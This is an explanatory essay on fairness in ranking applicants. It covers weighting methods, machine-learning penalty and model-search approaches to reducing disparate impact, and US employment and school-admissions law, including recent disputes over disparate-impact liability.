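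Potosky, Bobko and Roth, in *Some comments on pareto thinking, test validity, and adverse impact*, object that the method asks organisations to give up some validity in the hope of reducing adverse impact. This is true of an employer that already uses the best-predicting weights, but one that set its weights by habit or negotiation may be able to increase validity and reduce adverse impact at the same time.

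Giving a cognitive test less weight may also reduce predictive accuracy by less than psychologists used to think. Research published in 2022 found that earlier studies had considerably overestimated how well such tests predict performance, because they adjusted their correlations upward too much to account for employers observing only the people they hire. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, revisits the trade-off between predicting performance and reducing unequal impact in light of this finding. The 2007 example used unadjusted correlations, so the 2022 correction does not undermine it.

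### Do the gains survive with new applicants?

An employer estimates the validities and group gaps from a sample, so weights chosen to fit that sample partly reflect chance. De Corte and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting every validity, gap and correlation vary by up to half its value in either direction. Their optimal weights still did better than inferior ones on both goals in 61 to 70 per cent of comparisons, and did worse on both in at most 3 per cent.

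Song, Wee and Newman (2017), in *Diversity shrinkage*, simulated samples of applicants, which that test did not do. They found that the improvement in diversity often shrank when they applied the weights to new data. The loss was sizable for a mixture of cognitive and other inputs when the original sample had 500 people or fewer. For weights on the parts of a single cognitive test, it was usually negligible with at least 100 people. In samples of that size or larger, the optimised weights still typically did better than equal weights.

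Optimised weights may not outperform simple ones. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2022) compared optimised weights with fixed ones when an employer carries them from one sample to another. Optimised weights did better on average in pools of about 100 applicants or more, but some fixed weights could match them even in pools of 500. A small employer may therefore do as well with simple fixed weights, such as equal weights, as with optimised ones.

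### Machine-learning versions

A video interview can produce thousands of inputs, because a program can count every word an applicant uses. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of reducing group gaps in scores from such interviews. One removes the inputs that contribute most to the gaps relative to their predictive value. The other keeps every input but adds a penalty for group differences to the quantity that training minimizes. Rottman, Gardner and their colleagues work for HireVue, which sells this kind of assessment.

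| Method | Validity | Black–white gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.556 | 0.617 |
| 4,000 inputs removed | 0.418 | 0.073 |
| Light penalty | 0.543 | 0.412 |
| Heavy penalty | 0.482 | 0.046 |

The penalty worked better than removing inputs because it can adjust each input's weight instead of dropping the input entirely. The light penalty cut the gap by a third, with no statistically significant loss of validity. These figures rely on an algorithm that guessed each applicant's race from a name and a video image, which Rottman and colleagues acknowledge is a source of error.

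Because the penalty shrank the gap in predicted scores but not the gap in the outcome being predicted, the model also began to predict too high for groups with lower average outcomes and too low for the others. If the recorded outcomes are accurate, applicants from different groups with the same score no longer have the same expected outcome. If biased raters produced the outcomes, the penalty may be correcting an error, but which of these is true cannot be determined from the data.

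*Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty method in simulations and in six real assessment settings. The method often matched the validity of traditional scoring and consistently produced less risk of adverse impact. It was about as effective as Pareto-optimal weighting, did better when the model scored individual test items from fewer than 150 people, and was faster with many inputs. This is good support for the method from researchers outside the company that proposed it.

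### Searching among equally accurate models

Developers can also train many models and choose the one with the least disparate impact. This is possible because equally accurate models can make different predictions, which is called model multiplicity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would do a job well. One model rejects 20 capable women and accepts 20 unsuitable men, so it selects 70 men and 30 women. Another rejects 10 capable people of each sex and accepts 10 unsuitable people of each sex, so it selects 50 men and 50 women. Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants.

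Black and colleagues argue that a less discriminatory model is almost always available. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the limits of this claim. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do the job well, a perfectly accurate model selects 60 men and 40 women. The most accurate way to select equal numbers makes 20 mistakes among the 200 applicants, so it is 90 per cent accurate. Selecting equal numbers therefore has to reduce accuracy only if the original model was more than 90 per cent accurate, and few hiring models are likely to be. But this calculation assumes that the developer already knows who would do well, so it does not prove that anyone could use real application data to build a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate.

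Laufer and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a better model exists is NP-complete, even for a developer with full information about the population. This is a weak reason not to search, because with the same information a fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the least discriminatory model.

Overfitting is a more serious problem in court. A plaintiff could propose a rule that selects everyone who succeeded in the employer's old data and everyone in the new applicant pool. This rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but it is useless for hiring. A flexible model can overfit in a similar but less obvious way, and by the time of a trial both sides have usually seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably project to be at least as accurate and significantly less unequal.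 *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group.

In practice, searches for fairer models have produced modest gains. Laufer and colleagues sampled up to 100 retrained models at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and checked it on another. On census data about income, the gap fell by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Predictions also improved for random forests but got worse for logistic regression. On a smaller set of credit data, the gap did not fall significantly. In the income data, the chosen random forest was the fairest of the 100 on new data only 30 to 37 per cent of the time. A developer who searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, which is a reason not to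 treat the rejection as proof of bad faith.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, give a rule for when to stop searching, which answers critics who say that a duty to search would never end. The developer sets a threshold equal to the cost of training one more model divided by the value placed on a unit reduction in disparity. After each model, the program calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far, and multiplies it by an upper limit on the improvement. The search stops when the product falls below the threshold. The chance of improvement falls quickly. After 60 independent models, the next has a one in 61 chance of being the best.

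In tests on public data about income, employment and mortgages, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a per cent after about 60 models. The models often differed by about 20 percentage points in disparity but usually by less than 5 in accuracy. Each cost about $0.00004 to train, but Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000 people and warn that commercial models may cost more and vary less. The rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so it cannot rule out that a model with different inputs would be better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different types of model as a cheap first step.

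### Is the search blind to group membership?

De Corte and colleagues say their method complies with the ban on adjusting test scores by race because every applicant faces the same weights and cutoff. Black and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who compares models' racial effects makes no decision about an individual that depends on race. Changing one applicant's recorded race is a way to test this claim. If the employer chose its weights using last year's data, nobody's place changes. If it chose them using the current applicants, the change could lead it to choose different weights, so the claim is no longer strictly true. Under a group floor or p-fairness, the applicant's place can change.

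But group data still determined the choice of weights. In the two-input example, lowering the test's weight from 75 to 50 per cent means about four fewer white hires per 1,000 applicants, and the employer made the change because of its effect on the racial balance. Whether that motive is lawful depends mainly on how courts apply *Ricci* to decisions at the design stage.

A formula that applies the same weights to everyone can also conceal a proxy for race. The same employer could close the racial gap completely by giving the questionnaire a weight of 1 and the test a weight of −0.09. But this would mark applicants down for doing well on a test that predicts performance, and nobody would choose that weight except to change the racial balance. De Corte and colleagues let users forbid negative weights for this kind of reason. A weight of 50 per cent is much easier to defend, because an employer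 could choose it without knowing anyone's race.

Penalty methods fall between these cases. Rottman and colleagues warn that if managers give men lower ratings, an ordinary model may rely on the phrase "my husband" because it identifies the speaker as a woman. A penalty discourages the model from raising scores for the phrase, but the model may lower them instead to offset a gap elsewhere, much as the hiring model in Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley's simulation used long hair as a proxy for sex. Black and colleagues distinguish their proposal from training a model to equalise selection rates, which they say may raise legal concerns. An employer that uses a penalty should check which inputs gained weight and whether the job justifies using them.

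### Who should search, and at what cost?

Under Title VII the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative exists, but Black and colleagues argue that the employer's defence should also include showing that it made a reasonable search for one, because a model is hardly "necessary" if an equally accurate one with less impact was easy to find. Soon after *Griggs*, an appeals court imposed a similar burden in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, requiring employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. *Albemarle* shifted the burden to the plaintiff without expressly rejecting *Lorillard*, and in 2006 another appeals court still required employers to show the lack of alternatives. Under the Uniform Guidelines, validation should also include a reasonable search. These sources support an argument in court, but a general duty to search remains a proposal.

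The practical case for it is stronger. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data, which a rejected applicant does not have. Even with the company's cooperation, an outsider can struggle. Upstart, an online lender, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its credit model, which approved Black applicants at lower rates. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor took most of two years to find viable alternatives, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend one. Upstart then declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy too much.

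That dispute was about how much accuracy an alternative may lose. The monitor counted a model as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of error of the original's. This is a sensible minimum, because an employer can't show that it needs a difference it can't detect. In a validation study of 200 employees, a correlation of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the study could not distinguish the weights of 62.5 and 50 per cent in the example above. But a small study has a wide margin of error, so this test alone could force an employer to accept a real loss of accuracy. De Corte and colleagues call the acceptable loss beyond that margin a value judgment, and suggest that some people would accept 1 per cent and others 5 or 10.

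Courts are no more precise about how much an employer must spend on an alternative. The *Lorillard* court said that an employer may have to bear some extra administrative expense to eliminate discrimination. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), an appeals court rejected costly alternatives to a police promotion exam when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. Black and colleagues would expect employers to spend more when the disparity is larger, and would not let them count money already spent on the existing model. Retraining a small model or rerunning a merger with different weights costs so little that expense is a weak objection. Interviewing twice as many applicants or developing a new exam can cost enough to make the objection a serious one.

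## What does the law allow in ranking applicants for admission?

Schools have less reason than employers to look for a ranking method with less disparate impact, because a rejected student who sues over race generally has to prove that the school discriminated on purpose. A school that tries to correct a racial imbalance in its ranking of applicants also has fewer defences than an employer.

### Why students cannot sue over effects

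Title VI of the Civil Rights Act binds public schools and nearly all universities because they take federal money. The statute forbids only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies wrote rules under it that also banned methods with discriminatory effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval relied on one of these rules to challenge Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court assumed the rule was valid but held, by five votes to four, that private individuals could not sue to enforce it.

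That left enforcement to the agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules. The Education Department, which gives schools most of their federal money, wrote separate rules, but students cannot sue under those either. A university can therefore rank applicants by a test that nobody has validated, and a rejected applicant cannot use Title VI to make the university justify the test.

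Judge Hardiman (2026) notes in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia* that Title VI forbids the same intentional discrimination as the Equal Protection Clause. A private university that takes federal money must therefore meet the constitutional standard on race, although the Constitution does not bind it directly.

### The Harvard decision and racial floors

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully used race to choose students. The last step of Harvard's process was much like trimming a ranked list. Staff listed the candidates they might cut, with only four facts about each: race, whether a parent had attended Harvard, whether a coach had recruited them, and whether they were eligible for financial aid.

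Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, gave several reasons for rejecting this. Courts could not measure goals such as training future leaders, so they could not tell when a university had done enough. Race also counted against some applicants, because places are limited and a preference for one applicant takes a place from another. A lower court had found that Harvard's policy reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 per cent. Roberts also wrote that the policy relied on the stereotype that students of one race share a point of view, and that it had no end date. Over ten years, Black students had made up between 10.0 and 11.7 per cent of those Harvard admitted, which the majority took as a sign that the university was controlling their share.

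A racial floor in the top-k of an admissions list is harder to defend than what Harvard did, because it sets the number openly. In 2007 the Court rejected a similar constraint in Seattle, which used race only as a tie-breaker among applicants to popular high schools, when a school's share of white pupils was too far from the district's 41 per cent. That rule set both a floor and a ceiling. In 2003 the Court had also struck down the University of Michigan's practice of adding 20 points, on a 150-point scale, to the scores of applicants from underrepresented minorities.

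P-fairness by race is therefore almost certainly unlawful in admissions, and so is a looser constraint such as FA\*IR, which moves people only when a group falls below its minimum. Title VII limits group-conscious ranking but lets employers defend it as part of a voluntary affirmative action plan. Schools have only a narrow exception for remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. India, by contrast, reserves university places by law.

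The answer can differ for other characteristics. Title VI does not mention sex, and Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, does not cover admissions to private undergraduate colleges. Such a college could apply p-fairness to men and women without violating either statute.

The Court did allow universities to consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected his or her life". An admissions officer may credit the determination of someone who describes overcoming discrimination, but the credit must be for that person's qualities. The Court warned universities not to use essays to rebuild the system it had just struck down, which a program would do if it searched essays for clues to race and raised applicants accordingly.

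### What happens when a model stops using race

Some universities have explored models that rank applications so that staff can read the most promising ones first. After 2023, race could no longer be an input. Researchers led by Jinsook Lee at Cornell University studied the effect in two papers.

The first, *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission* (2023), used 14,915 applications to a selective American university from the 2022–23 cycle. Lee and colleagues trained models to predict whom the university admitted. Removing protected characteristics, including race and gender, made the predictions substantially worse. Adding information from essays and recommendation letters restored some of the accuracy and improved the gender balance of the predicted class, but it did not restore the share of applicants from underrepresented minorities in that class.

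In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), Lee and colleagues removed race from an existing ranking algorithm and compared the pools of top-ranked applicants. The share from underrepresented minorities fell from 53 to 20 per cent, while the pool's academic merit hardly changed. They measured merit by applicants' school records, so the study does not show which pool would have done better at university.

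They also retrained the algorithm repeatedly to see how much each person's rank depended on chance. Under any one policy, at most 9 per cent of applicants were consistently in the top 20 per cent, so more than half of those places went to people whom another run of the same algorithm might have left out. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. A university could reduce this instability by merging the rankings from many runs, but the merged list would keep any bias that the runs shared.

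A fall of this size in a model's top pool may not lead to an equal fall in the entering class, because staff read the applications and universities can change how they recruit. In the first year after the decision, changes in enrolment varied widely between universities. The Black share of the entering class fell from about 13 per cent to 5 per cent at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but stayed at 14 per cent at Yale.

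### Floors for schools and neighbourhoods

Many of the alternatives schools have tried are also fairness constraints, but they group applicants by school, neighbourhood or income band instead of race. Texas, for example, began in the late 1990s to guarantee places at its public universities to the top 10 per cent of every high school class. This ranks students by percentile within their own school, using the same method that race norming applies within racial groups.

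Such a plan changes the racial mix more when the schools are more segregated. Suppose a university has 20 places for 200 students from two schools of equal size. One school is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent Black, the other is the reverse, and each school's top students have the same racial mix as the school. If a single ranking takes 18 students from the first school and 2 from the second, it selects about four Black students. Taking the top tenth of each school selects ten. If both schools were half white and half Black, the university would admit ten Black students either way.

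*Affirmative Action and Its Race-Neutral Alternatives* (Zachary Bleemer, 2023) compares several admissions policies at the University of California. Affirmative action raised the enrolment of underrepresented minorities by more than 20 per cent. A percentage plan raised it by less than 4 per cent, and a broader review of each application raised it by about 7 per cent at the campuses that adopted it.

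Preferences for poorer applicants have a similar limit, because income and race are only partly correlated. In a 2018 simulation, Sean Reardon and colleagues found that preferences based on socioeconomic status alone could not produce as much racial diversity as racial preferences do. Combining them with recruitment aimed at minority students came close, but would probably be expensive.

These substitutes can also displace more high scorers than a racial preference would. Chicago's selective high schools fill 30 per cent of their places from a citywide ranking. They divide the rest equally among four tiers of neighbourhoods, grouped by socioeconomic status, and rank the applicants within each tier. Glenn Ellison and Parag Pathak (2021) calculated that using race directly, which the law rules out, would have produced the same minority representation at the top two schools and avoided about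 three-quarters of the drop in entrance scores caused by the tiers.

Lower entrance scores do not necessarily mean worse results. Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein followed students affected by the Texas plan. Students who gained access to the flagship university, from high schools that had sent few students there, became more likely to enrol in college and graduate, and some evidence suggested that they earned more. Students who lost access became no less likely to enrol or graduate, and earned no less. This is better evidence than any of the experiments on fair rankings offers, because the study measured what happened to people on both sides of the cutoff.

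### When a neutral policy counts as discrimination

A policy that never mentions race can still violate the Equal Protection Clause. Under *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), a case about a refusal to rezone land for housing, courts look for evidence of a discriminatory purpose in a decision's history, its effects and what officials said. A purpose is discriminatory if officials adopted the policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If plaintiffs prove both purpose and effect, the policy must pass the same strict test as an open racial preference.

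Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, a highly selective science and technology school, dropped its entrance tests in 2020. It reserved places for the top students at each middle school and gave extra credit to applicants from poorer families and from middle schools that had sent few students. According to JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School*, Asian American students received 65 to 75 per cent of offers before the change. Under the new policy they received 54 per cent, although they were slightly less than half of the applicants.

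In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a divided Fourth Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling for the parents who sued, partly because Asian American students still made up a larger share of offers than of applicants. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Justices Alito and Thomas dissented.

In Boston, the evidence of purpose was much stronger. During the pandemic, the city suspended the test for its three selective schools and filled most places by ranking students within zip codes. The trial judge found that three of the school committee's seven members had some racial animus, and that the committee had chosen the plan "precisely because of" its effect on racial demographics. The parents who sued still lost in the First Circuit, because white and Asian American students had not fallen below their share of the relevant population.

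Two other appeals courts have refused to make the group's overall share decisive. The Second Circuit (2024) considered changes to a programme that gives disadvantaged students places at New York's specialised high schools. The city's new rules made some Asian American students ineligible for a fifth of the places, but the number of Asian American students admitted rose in some years. The court held that a policy with a racial motive is still subject to review even if it did not reduce the group's total.

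In *Sargent*, the Third Circuit considered a Philadelphia school district policy that gave qualified applicants from six zip codes automatic admission to four selective high schools and entered other qualified applicants in a lottery. The district had earlier set a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of students qualified for selective schools from 33.8 to at least 52 per cent. The official whose office picked the zip codes said it had considered only how many students each had sent to the schools, not race. But as Hardiman explains, other officials had described why the district wanted a zip-code preference, and one of them said that "race is always a consideration". The court sent the case back for a trial on the policy's purpose and effect. Picking zip codes without considering race may therefore not protect a school whose reasons for wanting the preference were racial.

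### Montgomery County's lottery

The Supreme Court will decide how much the overall figures matter in a case about four selective middle-school programmes in Maryland. Until 2017, parents applied and the county chose pupils by an aptitude test, grades and teachers' recommendations. In 2018 the county began to screen every fifth grader, and it later compared each pupil's test scores only with those of pupils from schools with similar poverty levels.

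The pandemic made the aptitude test impractical, and in 2021 the county switched to a lottery. To enter, a pupil needs top grades and a score in the 85th percentile on a separate test, again only among pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. This comparison works like p-fairness with poverty bands as the groups, since about the same fraction of each band can meet the test requirement. According to Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed by the parents who sued, pupils at the least poor schools had to reach the 93rd percentile countywide in mathematics, while those at the poorest schools needed only the 60th. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the less poor schools.

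The district judge dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils' share of places exceeded their share of the pool. She also found no sign in the complaint that the county adopted the lottery for a racial purpose. The Fourth Circuit affirmed in February 2026 on the first ground only.

### How the baseline changes the result

The opinions and complaint in Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026) contain enough data to compare several years at Takoma Park, one of the two science programmes. The last column shows Asian American pupils' share of offers divided by their share of the pool.

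| Year and process | Share of pool | Share of offers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, parents apply | 31.7% | 39.3% | 1.24 |
| 2019, all pupils screened | 19.2% | 28.0% | 1.46 |
| 2020, all pupils screened | 16.1% | 35.4% | 2.20 |
| 2021, lottery | 13.2% | 20.8% | 1.58 |

Between 2017 and 2021, Asian American pupils' share of offers fell by almost half, yet the ratio rose. Relative to the pool, they did better under the lottery than in 2017, when parents had to apply, but worse than in 2020. The ratio rose overall mainly because screening everyone brought in many pupils whose parents would not have applied, which reduced the Asian American share of the pool. A school district can thus raise a group's ratio by widening the pool, without offering the group more places.

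Other baselines give other answers for 2021:

| Baseline | Who relies on it | Comparison | Result for Asian American pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the applicant pool | The county and the Fourth Circuit | 20.8% of Takoma Park offers, 13.2% of the pool | Over-represented |
| Share of offers under the old process | The parents | 20.8% of Takoma Park offers, 45.6% in 2015–17 | Down by more than half |
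| Share of top scorers in mathematics | The parents | 24% of places in the two science programmes, about 35% of top scorers | Under-represented |
| Treatment of pupils with the same score | The parents | A percentile of 93 needed at the least poor schools, 60 at the poorest | Harder to qualify at the schools where many are enrolled |

If the county had drawn its 200 science places at random from the top scorers, about 70 would have gone to Asian American pupils instead of 48. This comparison is rough because it assumes that 35 per cent of top scorers were Asian American, which is the parents' own estimate from a different test taken in 2019. The comparison by score is more precise but does not separate pupils by race, since a Black pupil at one of the least poor schools also needs the 93rd percentile.

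The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) dismisses the change from 2020 to 2021 as a one-year dip at two programmes. But the fall was about 2.6 standard errors at Takoma Park and about 2.0 at the other science programme, so chance is not a convincing explanation for either. The county also told the Court that the Asian American share had risen at the other two programmes. The district judge's figures show a rise at only one, from 24.3 to 32.0 per cent, and a fall at the other, from 23.9 to 22.3 per cent.

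### Which baseline should count?

The county argues that a policy burdens a group only if its members find it harder than others to get in, which comparing applicants with offers measures directly. Judge Heytens of the Fourth Circuit also objected to before-and-after comparisons because they would make the old policy's results a floor for every later policy. A school could then hardly replace a process that had itself been unfair to someone.

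In his 2024 dissent in the Virginia school case, Justice Alito used a hypothetical basketball team to argue against the applicant-pool baseline. In his example, Black students are 15 per cent of a high school but 10 of the 12 players on its team. The principal tells the coach that this is too many, and the coach drops five of them on a neutral pretext. Black students are still 42 per cent of the team, nearly three times their share of the school, so a court using that baseline would find no harm. The parents in Maryland make the same point about individuals, arguing that a child whom a school turns away because of race is no better off if many other children of that race get in.

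Alito's example is a strong argument against making the applicant pool the only test. Heytens's objection is weaker than it looks, because plaintiffs challenging a new policy would have to prove that the school wanted a group's share to fall, not just that it fell. But the objection shows why a before-and-after comparison is poor evidence of purpose when a school had good reasons to change its policy.

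The parents in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) asked the Supreme Court whether plaintiffs must show a disparate impact before a court may consider evidence of intent. According to the docket, the justices agreed on October 19 to decide the narrower question of whether plaintiffs must show that the group did worse than its share of the applicant pool. The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the county's on January 19, 2027.

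Even if the parents win at this stage, they may still lose the case. The Montgomery County Board of Education points out that the lottery was adopted in response to the pandemic, by different officials from those who began the earlier policy. It adds that the complaint quotes none of the officials who adopted the lottery saying anything about race. It also cites *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), in which the Supreme Court found that a strong race-neutral explanation outweighed officials' hostile remarks about Haitians. The parents reply that the county began the earlier policy for racial reasons and that the lottery continued it.

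A ruling for the parents would matter more to schools that choose their bands, weights or zip codes by comparing the racial results of each option. In the First and Fourth Circuits, such a school can now defeat a lawsuit by showing that the affected group still has at least its share of places. Without that defence, the school would have to explain its choice, and its own comparisons would be evidence against it. A school that chose poverty bands to reach poor children, and never calculated the effect on race, would face a much lower legal risk.

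## Is disparate-impact liability constitutional?

Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice with unequal racial results, so employers have a reason to compare the racial results of several options before choosing one. A school that chooses an admissions rule this way creates evidence against itself. In 2009 Justice Scalia argued that this pressure on employers may make Title VII's disparate-impact provisions unconstitutional, and in June 2026 the Justice Department built on his argument. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

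### Scalia's argument in *Ricci*

The Constitution bars the federal government from discriminating by race. In his separate opinion in the New Haven firefighters' case, Scalia reasoned that it must also bar Congress from making employers do so. He thought the disparate-impact provisions often did this, placing a "racial thumb on the scales" by requiring employers to look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. The majority decided the case under Title VII alone, which he said only postponed the "evil day" when the Court would have to rule on whether those provisions are constitutional.

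Scalia thought the law might be defended as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" employers who discriminate on purpose and hide it. But he doubted that the provisions fit this description, since an employer can be liable even if its motives were innocent.

The argument rests on a prediction that employers will adjust their results by race because this is cheaper than justifying their methods. That would be a bad strategy, because Title VII forbids the adjustment and, under *Teal*, a balanced final list does not prevent a suit over an earlier stage. An employer can also validate its test or replace an invalid one without ranking anyone by race.

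But disparate-impact law does put pressure on employers to balance their results by group. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies usually take no action against an employer whose overall results are balanced. Some computer scientists who wrote constraints that assign places by group cited the 80 per cent rule as a target, so some people do read the doctrine as a demand for similar numbers. How many employers act on that reading is unknown.

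### The safeguards in *Inclusive Communities*

The Court came closest to the constitutional question in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit had accused Texas of granting too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. By five votes to four, the Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It added that "serious constitutional questions" could arise if a statistical disparity were enough for liability, and it named several safeguards:

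- The plaintiff must show that a particular policy caused the disparity, so that defendants do not have to answer for disparities they did not create.
- The defendant must have leeway to explain the valid interest behind its policy.
- Before a court rejects that explanation, it must find that an available alternative has less impact and serves the defendant's legitimate needs.
- Courts should be wary of remedies that set racial targets or quotas.

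The Court warned that without such limits, defendants might adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits, which is close to Scalia's concern. However, the majority said the doctrine had always had these limits, and compared the second to the business necessity defence under Title VII. The decision therefore suggests that disparate-impact law is constitutional when courts apply it properly. It gives less support to the idea that Title VII needs a new and narrower test.

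### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether her agency's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9, concludes that it is not. The office, which advises federal agencies on the law, relied on the rule that a court should avoid a constitutional problem if the words of a law reasonably allow it, and did not call for courts to strike down the statute. It proposes reading the statute so that disparate impact is the evidentiary tool that Scalia described, and an employer is liable only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

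This reading makes a practice much easier to justify, because the employer has to show only that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, knowledge tests, SAT scores, background checks, high school graduation requirements and blind auditions are job related. Only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. The opinion's reasoning is that a sensible business motive makes a hidden racial motive less likely.

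The opinion therefore treats the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines as unlawful. It counts 34 items that the Guidelines list as essential for documenting a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

The plaintiff's task becomes harder because she must name the specific practice in her complaint, allege facts showing that it caused the disparity, and later prove it. She must also prove that an alternative with less impact would be equally effective, taking into account its cost and other burdens. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment prevails. On this view, refusing an alternative suggests that the employer wanted the unequal result only if the alternative had no downside.

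The opinion bases much of this on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about congressional districts. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids certain voting practices because of their discriminatory results, and courts had read it broadly for decades. In *Callais* the Supreme Court limited Section 2 to circumstances that support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Challengers must also offer another map that achieves the state's legitimate aims "just as well". The Office of Legal Counsel argues that Title VII needs a similar update.

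The opinion also concludes that majority groups can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as minorities, and that a wish for racial diversity can never be a business necessity. An employer that adopts a neutral ranking rule to raise one race's share of hires could therefore lose either because the rule counts as intentional discrimination or because it counts as a barrier with no link to the job.

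The opinion leaves age claims aside, because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification. Plaintiffs have had a weaker claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act than under Title VII, but the opinion could reverse this. In an age case, the employer would still have to prove that the factor it used was reasonable, while under Title VII the opinion would presume that most selection tests are reasonable. An older worker could then find it easier than a Black worker to make the employer defend the same test.

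### The reply, and what the statute says

On July 1, 2026, former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply, which Husch Blackwell summarises. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. The Office of Legal Counsel emphasises that the statute forbids discrimination "because of" race or sex. Both phrases appear in the same paragraph of the statute, so the 1964 text does not settle whether Title VII is limited to intentional discrimination.

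The 1991 amendments are much harder to reconcile with the opinion. Congress set out disparate impact as a violation in its own right and did not mention intent. It also excluded disparate-impact cases from the damages it created for intentional discrimination, which would make little sense if every successful disparate-impact case involved probable intent to discriminate.

The former officials object in particular to the presumption that selection procedures are job related. The statute supports their objection, because it requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related "for the position in question", and defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour reverses the burden and covers whole categories of tests, whatever the position.

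The opinion also departs from the statute by requiring every plaintiff to show an alternative practice. Under the statute, the plaintiff needs to show one only if the employer has justified the challenged practice. When the opinion quotes the provision on alternatives, it inserts "an equally effective" in brackets. It takes that standard from *Wards Cove*, which Congress set aside on this point, and from the part of *Watson* that lacked a majority.

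The opinion's argument about causation is stronger, since the statute does require a particular practice that causes the disparity. But the opinion omits the exception most relevant to merged rankings, which covers processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis.

Duke Power would probably have won *Griggs* under the opinion's standard, because the opinion presumes that diploma requirements and aptitude tests are job related. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That reading of the facts is plausible, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding intent to discriminate.

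The former officials also distinguish *Callais* because the state in that case had deliberately used race to draw districts. The remedies differ too, since a state that violates section 2 may have to consider race when it draws a new district, whereas an employer can simply stop using an invalid test. Congress also wrote out the burdens in a disparate-impact case step by step, which leaves courts less room for reinterpretation than the general wording of section 2 did.

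Under the opinion, an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative is evidence of intentional discrimination, even though adopting it in order to alter the racial balance is itself intentional discrimination. The employer might answer that it adopted the alternative to remove a needless barrier and not to alter the balance, but the opinion does not explain how a court should distinguish these motives.

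The opinion's interpretation of Title VII is weak except on causation. Its constitutional argument is more serious, because *Callais* shows that the present Court is willing to narrow a civil rights law that Congress had amended to cover results. If a majority came to share Scalia's view, it might still find that the text of Title VII does not allow the narrower reading. It would then have to strike down the provisions or uphold them as they are. The constitutional argument is also stronger for race than for sex, because the Constitution gives the government somewhat more room to distinguish by sex than by race.

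### Why the dispute matters for automated tools

Intent is hard to infer when a model ranks applicants, because the model has no motives and the employer may not know why it ranks one applicant above another. Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody can adequately explain. She and the other former officials call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check their automated tools for unjustified barriers. They expect the Justice Department's standard to encourage employers to use tools that nobody has properly validated.

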